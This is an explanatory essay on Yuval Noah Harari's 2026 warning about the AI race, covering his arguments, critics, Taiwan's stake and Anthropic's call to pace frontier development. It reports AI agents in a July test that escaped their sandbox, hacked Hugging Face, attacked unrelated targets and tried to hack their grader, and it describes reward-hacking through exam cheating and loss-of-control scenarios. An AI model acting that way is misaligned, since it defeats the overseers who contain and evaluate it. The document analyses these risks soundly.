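# Yuval Noah Harari's warning about the AI race at the 2026 Global Views Summit in Taiwan

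## What Harari told the summit

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books, especially *Sapiens*, have sold millions of copies. He has spent much of the 2020s warning about artificial intelligence. In October 2026 he gave a video keynote to the Global Views Summit in Taiwan about the AI race, the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. He said that AI could surpass humans within years, or a decade at most. He also said that nobody in the race is slowing down, even though they know the risks, and that humanity could lose control of the world and its own future.

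The summit (遠見高峰會) is the annual conference of *Global Views Monthly*, a Taiwanese business and current-affairs magazine. The magazine belongs to the same group as Harari's Taiwanese publisher, Commonwealth Publishing. The claims below are summaries, not quotations. The lack of exact wording matters most for two of them: the forecast, which depends on the phrase "at most", and the description of the race as nearly mad, which could be a translation back from Chinese. The exact day, the venue, the title of the talk, the audience and any exchange with a moderator are also unconfirmed.

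### The claims

Taken literally, the forecast says AI will pass humans no later than about October 2036. That is stronger than what Harari told *The Economist* over the summer. InternetUA reported in *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) that he thought AI would quite likely outdo humans intellectually in ten years, on current trends. He may have grown more confident between August and October, but a summary can easily turn "probably within ten years" into "ten years at most", so it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference.

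Whether ten years is a bold or a cautious forecast also depends heavily on how broadly AI is supposed to surpass humans. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and humans did not lose control as a result. Harari presumably means something far more general.

Harari's statement that nobody is slowing down is more interesting if read to mean that no one has slowed enough to change the overall pace. Taken literally, it would be false if a single company stopped training for a week, even though the race would go on much as before. The question of slowing down was already public when he spoke. In September a Japanese news programme had asked Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, whether it was time to slow AI down, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026).

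When Harari says the risks are known, he means that AI developers themselves concede the danger, not that anyone has measured it. *AI 與人類信任危機*, by the Taiwanese blogger robertyjlai (2026), summarises a talk Harari gave at Keio University in Tokyo in 2025. He drew on conversations with the heads of leading AI companies in the United States and China, and with politicians. He reported that these people accept that superintelligence carries a grave risk of human extinction and would like to slow down, but believe they cannot because a ruthless rival would then win.

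The same blog post may help explain the near-madness. The blogger uses 瀕臨瘋狂邊緣, "on the verge of madness", for what Harari calls a "paradox of trust" in Scraps from the Loft's English transcript *AI and the Paradox of Trust*. The paradox is that developers who say they cannot trust their human rivals expect to trust the superintelligence they are building. If Harari meant the same thing in Taiwan, he was criticizing the reasoning behind the race more than its speed. But one Chinese rendering of a different talk isn't enough to establish what he told the summit, or whether "mad" was his English word.

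The last claim, that humanity could lose control of the world and its future, describes a possibility, and Harari has been careful elsewhere to present it as one. In *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (数智奔流, 2026), a Chinese version of the *Economist* interview, he insists that humans still hold control in 2026 and that what happens next is up to them.

It is unconfirmed whether Harari offered the summit a remedy, but his other appearances that year suggest what it might have been. *Manila Summit Warns Against Race to Superintelligence* (Kiripost, 2026) reports that "don't race to superintelligence" was a central theme of his discussion with the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa at the Social Good Summit in Manila. He met Ressa again in London on 5 October. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI*, he argued that the public still has time to compare the directions AI could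 take and choose among them politically, and he advised people to join communities of real human beings they can trust.

### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement over a speech like this comes from familiar-sounding terms that have technical meanings, so it helps to define them early.

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier eighteen months ago may be unremarkable now. People who propose slowing AI down usually mean slowing the training of new frontier models, not the use of translation software or spam filters.

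An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. 林 gives the example of a shop that hands its customer messages over to an AI. If the owner asks only for quick replies, the system may write fluent ones that promise refunds nobody authorised. The owner can catch this mistake if the system only drafts replies, but an agent that sends them itself has already committed the shop to the refunds.

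Harari uses "agent" more broadly than engineers do. In robertyjlai's account of the Keio talk, Harari contrasted AI with the printing press and the nuclear reactor. A reactor can power a city, but it cannot decide to invent the next generation of reactors. AI, he argued, can make decisions and devise new weapons or strategies without human intervention, which makes it the first technology that is more than a tool. By his definition, even a system that only ranks news stories could count as an agent, though it would not meet the engineers' narrower definition because it doesn't plan a series of actions.

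*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is a much higher bar than outperforming most people at most office work, or outperforming experts in a few fields such as mathematics and programming. A decade might be long enough to reach one of these but not another. The three are easy to confuse, and Harari's phrase "surpass humans" could mean any of them.

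*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Tang gave Japanese viewers an example of how it fails. In SayIt's record of the interview, Tang describes an AI that cares only about its score and about coming top in an exam. It might decide that cheating would serve just as well, or even break into the teacher's office and take the answers, since that too would put it in first place. The trainers wanted a system that knows the material but rewarded a high mark, so once the system was capable enough to find another way to get the mark, it could cheat without malfunctioning.

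Finally, *loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. It doesn't require a hostile machine or a dramatic takeover, and it doesn't obviously require superintelligence. In an April 2026 article for Commonwealth Publishing, which 林 summarises, Harari argued that AI skilled in only a few areas can gain influence through the routine work of large organisations, such as payroll, contracts and records.

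The Taiwanese cabinet's guidelines on generative AI leave the final judgement with the official handling the case. They require that official to check what the AI produces, and they forbid using unconfirmed output as the sole basis for a decision. The guidelines are advisory and carry no penalties, 林 notes. An official who signs whatever the system drafts, because checking it would take all week, formally keeps the final judgement but gives up most of the control the rule is meant to protect. Harari's warning concerns a similar loss of control in armies, banks and governments.

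### A military historian on AI

Harari originally specialised in the military history of the Middle Ages and the early modern period. He took his doctorate at Oxford about 25 years ago, working on knights, castles and the gunpowder revolution, as 新浪网 recounts in *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026). He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the species in which he argued that humans outdid other animals because large numbers of strangers could cooperate through shared beliefs in things like money, gods and nations. He continued that history into the future in *Homo Deus*, and in *Nexus* (2024) he traced information networks from the Stone Age to AI.

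In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari listed three global threats: nuclear war, uncontrolled biotechnology, and information technology, including AI. By *Nexus*, information technology had become his main concern. Keio University's president, Kohei Ito, asked him to explain this change in a conversation the university published as *【Event Report】 Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*. According to the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari is now also a Distinguished Research Fellow of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival.

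Harari works on very large questions, including whether history has a direction and whether people became happier as it unfolded, according to the World Economic Forum's biography, *Yuval Noah Harari*. In an exchange that 数智奔流 translated, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, told him that not every historian is willing to make bold predictions about the future. She meant it as praise, but most historians hold back because knowledge of the past gives only loose guidance about when things will happen.

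So his authority varies a good deal from claim to claim. He has relevant knowledge of how societies build trust, how institutions hand over power without quite noticing, and how rivals talk themselves into arms races. He has heard what AI developers say in private, but others can't easily check his account. He has no special standing on when AI will surpass humans, because he is not a computer scientist and doesn't build or test AI models. When he gave his ten-year figure in August, he was agreeing with a prediction by Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. Harari's eloquence isn't evidence for or against the forecast, which needs support from people who measure what AI systems can do.

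### Taiwan's stake

A warning about the AI race has particular significance in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running together for months. American developers therefore depend on factories on an island that China, the other main contender, claims as its territory. A war or blockade in the Taiwan Strait would interrupt the race more abruptly than any treaty. Because chips are much easier to count than ideas, this concentration of manufacturing also makes Taiwan important to anyone who wants to slow the race deliberately.

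Taiwan supplies hardware for the AI race but is not a leading contender in it. The journalist 劉 (2026) reports in *台灣做得出全球AI伺服器，傳產卻搶不到AI工程師* that Taiwan can build AI servers for the world, but its traditional manufacturers struggle to hire AI engineers and it ranks only 33rd for talent. Most of the decisions that Harari wants people to make about frontier models fall to companies and governments elsewhere, so Taiwan has limited say in them even though it earns a great deal from them.

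Taiwan's public figures have tended to ask for AI guided by human judgement rather than for less AI. Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, represented Taiwan at the November 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called for human judgement to guide AI and linked its sustainable development to a resilient chip supply chain, but the Presidential Office announced no funding, targets or timeline, EconoTimes reported in *Taiwan's APEC Envoy Calls for Human Judgment in AI Development* (2026).

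Tang's answer to the Japanese programme was more specific and partly differed from Harari's. Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. In the interview, which SayIt archived, Tang argued that known safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating and should receive the computing power that would otherwise go into systems beyond human understanding. This would stop the part of the race that frightens Harari. It would also leave demand for Taiwanese chips largely intact, which a general slowdown might not.

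## Harari's argument for slowing the race

Harari has never set out the reasoning behind the keynote as a formal argument. It is spread across *Nexus* and the many talks and interviews he gave in 2025 and 2026. The examples vary, but the steps stay much the same:

1. AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent things.
2. Its intelligence is alien, so knowing how people think is a poor guide to what it will do.
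3. Human power rests on language, and on institutions made of words, such as law and money. AI now handles words too, and will soon handle them better than people do.
4. People will hand decisions over to AI because it is convenient and gives them an advantage.
5. The trust paradox keeps developers racing even though they know the risks.

If all this is right, humans will probably lose control unless something changes. Harari concludes that they should slow the race while they still can, and meanwhile keep AI from acquiring legal power of its own.

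Harari's exact words are easier to establish for some statements than for others. There are English transcripts of his January 2026 Davos talk and of a talk posted that July, and an edited extract of his October conversation in London. The *Economist* interview, which AI時代潮's *我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026) dates to around 20 August, circulates mostly in translation, and the translations disagree. In ИноСМИ's Russian version, *ИИ нас победит* (2026), Harari says AI will defeat us in ten years if the race keeps accelerating. In 数智奔流's Chinese version, he makes the much weaker claim that AI will take over a large number of fields.

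### Agents and tools

Harari distinguishes tools, which leave every decision to the person using them, from agents, which can decide for themselves. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, his example of a tool was a knife, whose owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone. He said AI is a knife that can decide for itself. In *The next 50 years* (2026), the July talk, he used two historical examples. Gutenberg's printing press could not choose to print the Bible, and it could not write a book or invent the radio. The atom bomb could not choose Hiroshima over Tokyo, and it could not invent the hydrogen bomb. Both technologies changed the world, so the distinction does not depend on how powerful or dangerous a technology is. In El País's *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath* (2026), an interview held in Lisbon on 8 July, his example of an agent was an armed drone that chooses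 which of two buildings to hit.

Harari gave his fullest definition in a lecture at Oxford, which 新浪网 published in Chinese on 16 July 2026. He said an agent should be able to learn things its creators don't know and change in ways they can't foresee, but it doesn't need consciousness. An ordinary coffee machine doesn't qualify because it only follows a fixed program when someone presses the button. It would be AI if it had watched you for weeks and made you an espresso before you touched it. If it offered you a drink of its own invention the next day, there would be no doubt. Harari knew of no such machine on the market, but he thinks programs that play chess and Go already meet the standard within their narrow fields. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat a Go champion by playing in a way that human players had not thought of.

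Some sceptics reply that a chess program is helpless outside a board that humans invented and without electricity that humans supply. Harari answered in Oxford that every intelligence depends on surroundings it didn't create. Fish did not make the ocean, and a person dropped on Mars would fare about as well as a chess program in the jungle. This is a good answer to the claim that dependence rules out agency. It does less to show that humans would lose control, because power stations, unlike the ocean, are run by people who could turn them off. That would be much harder once hospitals and payrolls relied on AI.

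A more political objection is that the word "agent" hides the companies responsible. If an algorithm "decides" to spread hatred, nobody at the firm that built it seems to have decided anything. Harari's language sometimes invites this objection. At Keio University he spoke of algorithms that intentionally spread lies and hatred, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). In his more careful account in *The Economist*, people gave the algorithm the goal of increasing user engagement, and it found that hatred and fear serve that goal.

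But he does blame the companies. He told the Keio students that a firm should be held accountable if it knowingly recommends hateful conspiracy theories to millions and makes money from it. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an August interview, presents his case for fearing American technology companies more than killer robots. The Spanish version, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (Abe, 2026), takes its headline from his charge that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to those companies. The two positions don't really conflict, since employees also make decisions and their employers still answer for much of what they do at work.

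### An alien intelligence

Harari uses "alien" to mean inorganic and unlike us, not hostile. The idea was already central when he was promoting *Nexus*, as in Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, which presents AI as an alien agent. robertyjlai reports that at Keio, Harari answered "never" to the question of when AI would reach human-level intelligence. Aeroplanes never reached the level of birds either; they fly faster and in a different way. On this view, AI could be far better than any human at many tasks without ever resembling a human mind.

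He also distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue goals and get around obstacles, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain and love. A chess program, for example, isn't happy when it wins. People usually predict each other's behavior by imagining what they would want or fear in the same position, which works badly for an AI that may not want or fear anything.

Harari doesn't always stick to this. At Davos he told a story, which he said was part myth, about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. He thinks leaders who want AI to fight their wars are making the same mistake. But the mercenaries acted out of human greed, and if AI is as alien as Harari says, we can learn very little about it from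 their behaviour.

The point does not depend on the mercenary example, since money, computing power or freedom from interference could help a system pursue almost any goal. But if an alien intelligence is unpredictable, nobody can be confident that it will take over, so this step of the argument supports caution more than a prediction of disaster.

### Institutions made of words

Harari has relied on the claim about language for years. In 2023 he argued, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, that AI's command of language threatened civilisation from an unexpected direction. The claim comes from his argument in *Sapiens* about cooperation between strangers. In Oxford he said that this cooperation works through legal systems, banks, churches and states. In his account, lawyers, accountants and officials all use words to build trust between people who have never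 met.

So he expects AI bureaucrats rather than killer robots. AI can remember every law and every transaction a bank has made, which no lawyer or accountant can do. In the Oxford lecture he predicted that AI bankers, administrators and judges would decide on loans, university places and prison sentences. He thinks this shift has already happened in the media. Newspaper editors used to determine what millions of people talked about, and both Lenin and Mussolini edited newspapers before they ruled countries. Now algorithms choose what people see on X, TikTok and Instagram.

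At Davos he concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion. That conclusion is too quick, because a court's judgment has force when police, officials and the losing side act on it, however well or badly the judge wrote it. Ministers make the law even though many academics know it better. Harari still has to explain why people would let the better writer decide, and his explanation is convenience.

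Another common objection is that AI is only "glorified autocomplete", which predicts the next word without thinking. Harari replies that he often begins a sentence without knowing how it will end, and that people don't know where their next word comes from either. Introspection is weak evidence about how brains work and even weaker evidence about how AI works. But his argument hardly depends on this reply, because a bank that uses AI to approve loans cares about the quality of the approvals regardless of whether the system thinks.

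The history behind this step has drawn more serious criticism. In the July talk Harari said there was no known case of a large-scale democracy before modern times, because millions of people couldn't hold a political conversation without newspapers or something like them. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* attacks this claim as it appears in *Nexus*. The reviewer accepts that the Roman republic's means of communication may have been too weak for mass democracy across an empire, but complains that Harari passes over inconvenient details. The reviewer asks why anyone should trust Harari on the future if he is this slapdash about the past, and also accuses him of slanting his argument in favour of AI and against human agency.

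Others find the same fault in his work generally. The historian Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, says the alarm about AI in *Nexus* rests on shallow scholarship. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan argued in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022) that he sacrifices science for sensationalism and makes many errors. Her essay came out two years before *Nexus*, so it bears on his habits and not on this argument. Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, is gentler and funnier. He describes Harari as what Silicon Valley would like a chatbot to be, since he raids libraries and turns history into bullet points.

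The Davos talk contains a small example of what bothers them. Harari told the audience that AIs had coined a word for humans, "the watchers", and that he had heard about it that day, but he didn't say which AIs or what had prompted them.

Harari defended his work at Keio by saying that he connects academic fields and writes so that a high-school student can follow. That excuses leaving out detail, but not choosing cases because they suit his argument. Still, this step of the argument depends less on Roman history than on the claim that large institutions run on documents and records, which few historians would dispute. The criticism applies more strongly to his use of words like "anything" and to his confidence about what happens next.

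### Finance, step by step

Finance is Harari's main example of how people could give up control without anyone seizing it. He used it at Davos and explained it in most detail for *The Economist* in August.

Harari's argument begins with how money creates trust between strangers. In his example, he gives a stranger in a market a piece of gold, which she can't eat, and she gives him bread. He sees the history of finance as a series of more and more sophisticated ways to make strangers trust one another, each harder to understand than the last. Few people can follow the bond market, because it already takes a lot of data and difficult mathematics.

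AI handles both easily, so people start asking it what to do. At Davos the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the session, suggested that people might go on valuing human thinkers, just as they still watch Olympic runners who are slower than cars. Harari replied by asking whether people would follow a human financial adviser whose life story they can sympathise with, or an AI that has no story or emotions but gives better advice. Most people with a pension would fairly clearly choose the AI, and a fund manager who chose the human out of sympathy would lose clients to one who didn't.

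Then AI systems begin to create their own financial instruments, which are more complex than any bond or share and which humans can't understand. People become like horses, which can see that they are being traded for a few shiny coins but don't know what money is.

Finally the market crashes, and an adviser runs to tell the president that nobody knows why. The AI recommends a measure, and nobody knows the reason for that either. The president is still formally in charge and can refuse, but she has no other advice to act on.

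Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* asked whether such a collapse would destroy trust in the system, as in 2007 and 2008 but worse. Harari answered that trust moves rather than disappears. People who distrust bankers trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust journalists get their news from algorithmic feeds. In ИноСМИ's translation, he calls cryptocurrency money that AI created. This doesn't fit his own definition of AI, because Bitcoin follows rules that humans wrote and neither learns nor invents anything. By the coffee-machine test, it is a tool. Trusting Bitcoin means trusting a fixed procedure that experts can inspect, which is nearly the opposite of trusting an AI that nobody understands.

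The new instruments are the weakest part of the story. A regulator can ban a product without understanding it, simply because nobody can explain how it works. Harari anticipated this objection at Davos, where he asked what a country would do if the United States allowed such products. The country could open its markets to them, or keep them out and cut itself off from American finance. So the example depends on competition between countries as well as on the abilities of AI.

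He sees the same handover in war. At Keio, he said that military officers used to spend days choosing a target and that AI now does it in seconds. Some people told him that a human analyst checks all the information afterwards, while others told him that the check takes thirty seconds at most.

Neither example requires superintelligence. Harari says that the "primitive" algorithms of social media were enough to change the world. If the danger comes from handing decisions to AI, slowing the training of frontier models would remove only part of it. Rules about which decisions a human must make, and must be able to explain, would reduce the danger more.

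### The trust paradox

The trust paradox is Harari's explanation of why people who know the risks keep developing AI. He described it at Keio on 16 March 2025, according to the university's report, though robertyjlai dates the talk to late May. It comes from two questions he asks people at leading developers (he named OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu). He asks why they are in such a rush, and some blame their rivals. He then asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, and they say yes.

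Harari finds this absurd because humans have had thousands of years to learn to trust one another, and now rely on strangers on the other side of the world for much of their food, clothing and medicine. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI, let alone with large numbers of such systems interacting. He also said in the July talk that Silicon Valley makes a contradictory promise, to create a god that will also be our slave.

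The developers may not be contradicting themselves, though. They could distrust both rivals and AI and still think, perhaps mistakenly, that their own AI is the smaller risk, because they chose how to train it and can test the result. Harari's argument from experience is stronger. Developers know roughly how badly a human rival might behave, but they don't know this about a superintelligence, because none exists yet. Besides, if every developer thinks that its own AI will be safe and everyone else's will be dangerous, some of them must be wrong.

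The potential gains in power also give rivals a reason to keep racing. In *The next 50 years*, Harari compared AI with earlier empires. Rome could not move Egypt's wheat fields to Italy, and Britain could not move Malaya's rubber plantations to Cornwall, so some power always stayed in the provinces. The data and code behind AI can all sit in one or two countries. A Roman merchant who sold swords to the Goths also had no way to disable them later, whereas a country that exports AI can switch it off from home. Harari means this as a warning about concentrated power, but it also gives American and Chinese officials a very strong argument for racing. That makes it harder for him to explain how rivals could slow down together.

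### Why he rejects "inevitable"

In August, Harari agreed with Elon Musk's ten-year forecast and accepted his prediction that humans would probably not control AI by then. But InternetUA reported that he refused to call the outcome inevitable, saying the word relieves the people building AI of responsibility. He imitated Musk asking what he could do about it, when he was only the richest man in the world and only ran one of the largest companies developing AI.

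He also doubted that Musk's views fit together. Musk expected AI to take over in ten years but worried that Muslim immigration would lead to civil war in Britain in twenty. He expected money to disappear but wanted to save money by cutting aid to Africa. These inconsistencies suggest that Musk hasn't thought through his own forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong.

The better reason for rejecting the word "inevitable" is that the forecast is conditional. AI takes over if the race continues, which depends on what people do. The race can seem inevitable to a single company, which may be right that the others would carry on without it. But that doesn't make it inevitable for all the companies together, or for the governments that could regulate them.

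Harari's claim that humans still held control in 2026 rests mainly on ability and law. At Davos, he said that "at the present moment, we still think better". An AI also could not yet own property or sue anyone in its own right, and parliaments could still decide whether it ever would. On 5 October, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he told Maria Ressa that humans were in control "right now", but that wrong decisions could give something else control of the future within a very short time. He said he knew of no case, in history or evolution, of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and pointed out that chickens don't control humans.

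The comparison with chickens assumes a very large gap in intelligence. When the gap is smaller, the less intelligent side often keeps control, as when boards dismiss executives who are cleverer than they are or voters dismiss governments full of experts. Harari's claim that humans are still in control is also not quite consistent with his view that algorithms already run the media. He can fairly reply that governments could still regulate those algorithms if they chose to, so humans still have that control but have neglected to use it.

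Harari's appeal to humanity to choose raises a philosophical difficulty, because he has argued in earlier books that free will is a myth. A Spanish scholarly article, *Yuval N. Harari*, finds that his contradictions are most marked when he writes about human freedom. The difficulty is less serious here than it looks, because a society's future can depend on its decisions even if each decision has causes, and Harari's warning may be one of those causes.

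### What he proposes

Harari doesn't want to stop AI. When Ressa asked in London whether development should stop or pause, he said this was obviously not what they advocated, because AI could do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He wanted people to use existing AI for these purposes instead of racing to superintelligence, and he called that race ideological and almost religious. In August, in 数智奔流's version of his remarks, he had asked more modestly for AI to develop safely and a little more slowly. At Keio he said the reason was that humans are very adaptable but need time.

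He also wants developers to spend more on safety. In the July talk he said they spend about $100 making AI more capable for every $1 making it safe, and that nobody would accept such a ratio in aviation or pharmaceuticals. He cited no source for the figure, which would depend heavily on what counts as safety.

Harari's most specific proposal is to deny AI legal personhood. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as the right to own property or sue in court. Companies are legal persons, and so are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Harari says this has been a convenient fiction until now, because humans made the decisions for them. An AI could make its own decisions, so it could run a company with no human executives, shareholders or employees, hold a bank account and invest the profits.

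Harari thinks granting AIs personhood is dangerous because companies could escape liability by letting an AI take the blame, and the AI would have little to fear from the law. The prospect of prison deters many human chief executives who might be tempted to commit a crime to save a failing firm, but it would not deter an AI chief executive. In July he said that Argentina's government had announced a month earlier that it would grant AIs personhood. By August, in the Chinese version, he described this as a plan under consideration. His greatest fear is that AIs will come to be treated as persons without anyone deciding that they should be, as happened on social media, where bots have passed for people for at least a decade.

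Minton Beddoes asked whether refusing rights to AIs that seemed to suffer might repeat the way humans have treated animals. Harari agrees that suffering is what matters morally, but he points out that animals never took part in the debate about animal rights, while AIs would know about the debate and could use their command of language to win it. That is a reason to distrust what an AI says about its own feelings, but it doesn't settle whether the AI has any. A company run entirely by AI could also get around the ban by hiring a human director to sign whatever the system produced, and the arrangement would look legally ordinary.

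AI時代潮, which summarises the *Economist* interview, adds that Harari would ban AI from posing as human or pretending to be conscious. He wanted American voters to ask politicians before the November midterms whether they would slow the race and how they would stop companies from selling AI companions to children. Immerwahr had asked whether the warning in *Nexus* helped anyone avoid the dangers it described. Harari had more of an answer by 2026, since a legislature could act on these proposals.

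Harari's most ambitious and vaguest proposal is to rebuild trust between people. At Keio he called distrust between humans a bigger crisis than AI, because it is what makes AI so dangerous. Asked what he would research at the university's new centre, he chose how to build trust, with help from biology, psychology, economics and computer science. According to Alfa Press' *New York Times Interview/ Harari* (2026), he told Ezra Klein in a May 2026 *New York Times* interview that humanity has progressed through cooperation and not through violence. But trust between great powers usually takes decades to build, and Harari thinks there may be less than one decade left. If he is right about the timing, any agreement would have to work between governments that still distrust each other.

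### From *Nexus* to November 2026

Harari told the Keio audience that when he wrote *Homo Deus*, he thought all this might be hundreds of years away. By *Nexus* in 2024 he considered it urgent, but his remedy was mainly to build institutions that, as Australian Book Review describes them, combine the powers of humans and computers. At Keio six months later, he said that the chance of a global agreement on AI had disappeared since the American election. He also said developers were telling him that they could match the full range of human abilities within five years, or even one.

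At Davos in January 2026 he asked leaders to decide about legal personhood for AI, but did not ask them to slow development. He called for a slowdown in the *Economist* interview in August, and warned that humanity would lose control of the world and its future if it made the wrong choices in the next few years. He gave the summit in Taiwan a very similar warning. By 5 October he had narrowed the demand to superintelligence. He was also less definite about time that evening. When Ressa asked how long people had to act, he said that nobody had any idea. That answer is hard to reconcile with a deadline of ten years at most, although the time left to act may differ from the time until AI surpasses humans.

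On 18 November he appeared in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in The Humanist Review, which Microsoft owns. They discussed whether vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend, which is the worry behind his finance example. Eight days later, in *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*, Kalaycı (2026) attacked the pairing from the Turkish left, arguing that Harari's kind of history and monopoly capital share an ideology. The charge is odd, since Harari had spent the summer telling interviewers to fear technology companies, but Microsoft's role as host makes it easier to understand. By his own account, people at Microsoft and other developers had told him that they couldn't slow down.

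## Developers and governments that keep going, and scholars who doubt the framing

A month before the summit, some developers said in public what they had told Harari in private. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower progress at the frontier, and several of his rivals quickly agreed. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed. Other critics accept that AI will transform society but doubt that the pace of new models matters as much as either side thinks.

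### Slowing down, but only together

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

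By "pacing," Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He did not ask for a halt, and he expects that progress would still seem fast.

Even so, Amodei had changed his position. In January he had published an essay on the dangers of AI, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Those remedies did not include a general slowdown. Amodei argued then that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

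By September two things had changed Amodei's mind. One was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, at Anthropic and across the industry. He thinks that, if this goes unchecked, AI systems could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control them.

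The other was an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. The Taiwanese psychiatrist and columnist 夏一新 (2026) explains in *AI真的失控了嗎？科技巨頭開始踩煞車* that the agents combined several security flaws to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

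Amodei acknowledges that the damage was small, but he fears what more capable agents could do if they were just as badly aligned. He worries that in six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The general inference is reasonable, since capabilities were improving quickly and nobody had shown that alignment was keeping up. The dates and the dollar figure are much less certain, and he presents them only as a worry.

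Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking for one. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

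Amodei at least explains what the extra time is for, which people calling for a slowdown often don't. But someone could make the same argument in 2028, when researchers will presumably be able to learn even more from the models. He has to believe that current models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to apply, but weak enough to study safely. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that they are similar enough, but also that they are too capable to study safely.

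His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess alignment during training as well as afterwards.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult.
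3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, and take seriously the problem of verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its word.

Amodei says that companies and governments don't have to take the steps strictly in this order. Anthropic could take the first one alone, and it promised to do so immediately. Evaluators can verify a slowdown, but their presence doesn't cause one. The second step requires cooperation from Anthropic's rivals and the third from China. In September, therefore, Amodei could promise an inspection but only ask for a slowdown. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic added some restraints of its own in November, including a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next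 one.

Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that doing so would achieve very little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, quotes the company at second hand as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. In a letter reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers likewise wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

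Amodei also thinks a careful company does more good at the front of the race than behind it. Amodei (2026) gives an example from recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A more serious problem is that any leading developer could defend its lead the same way, since each is likely to think of itself as the careful one.

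His position on a complete pause is less clear. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause at the frontier if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are consistent if he thinks nobody can meet that condition, but less so if he thinks even such a pause would be undesirable because it would postpone AI's benefits.

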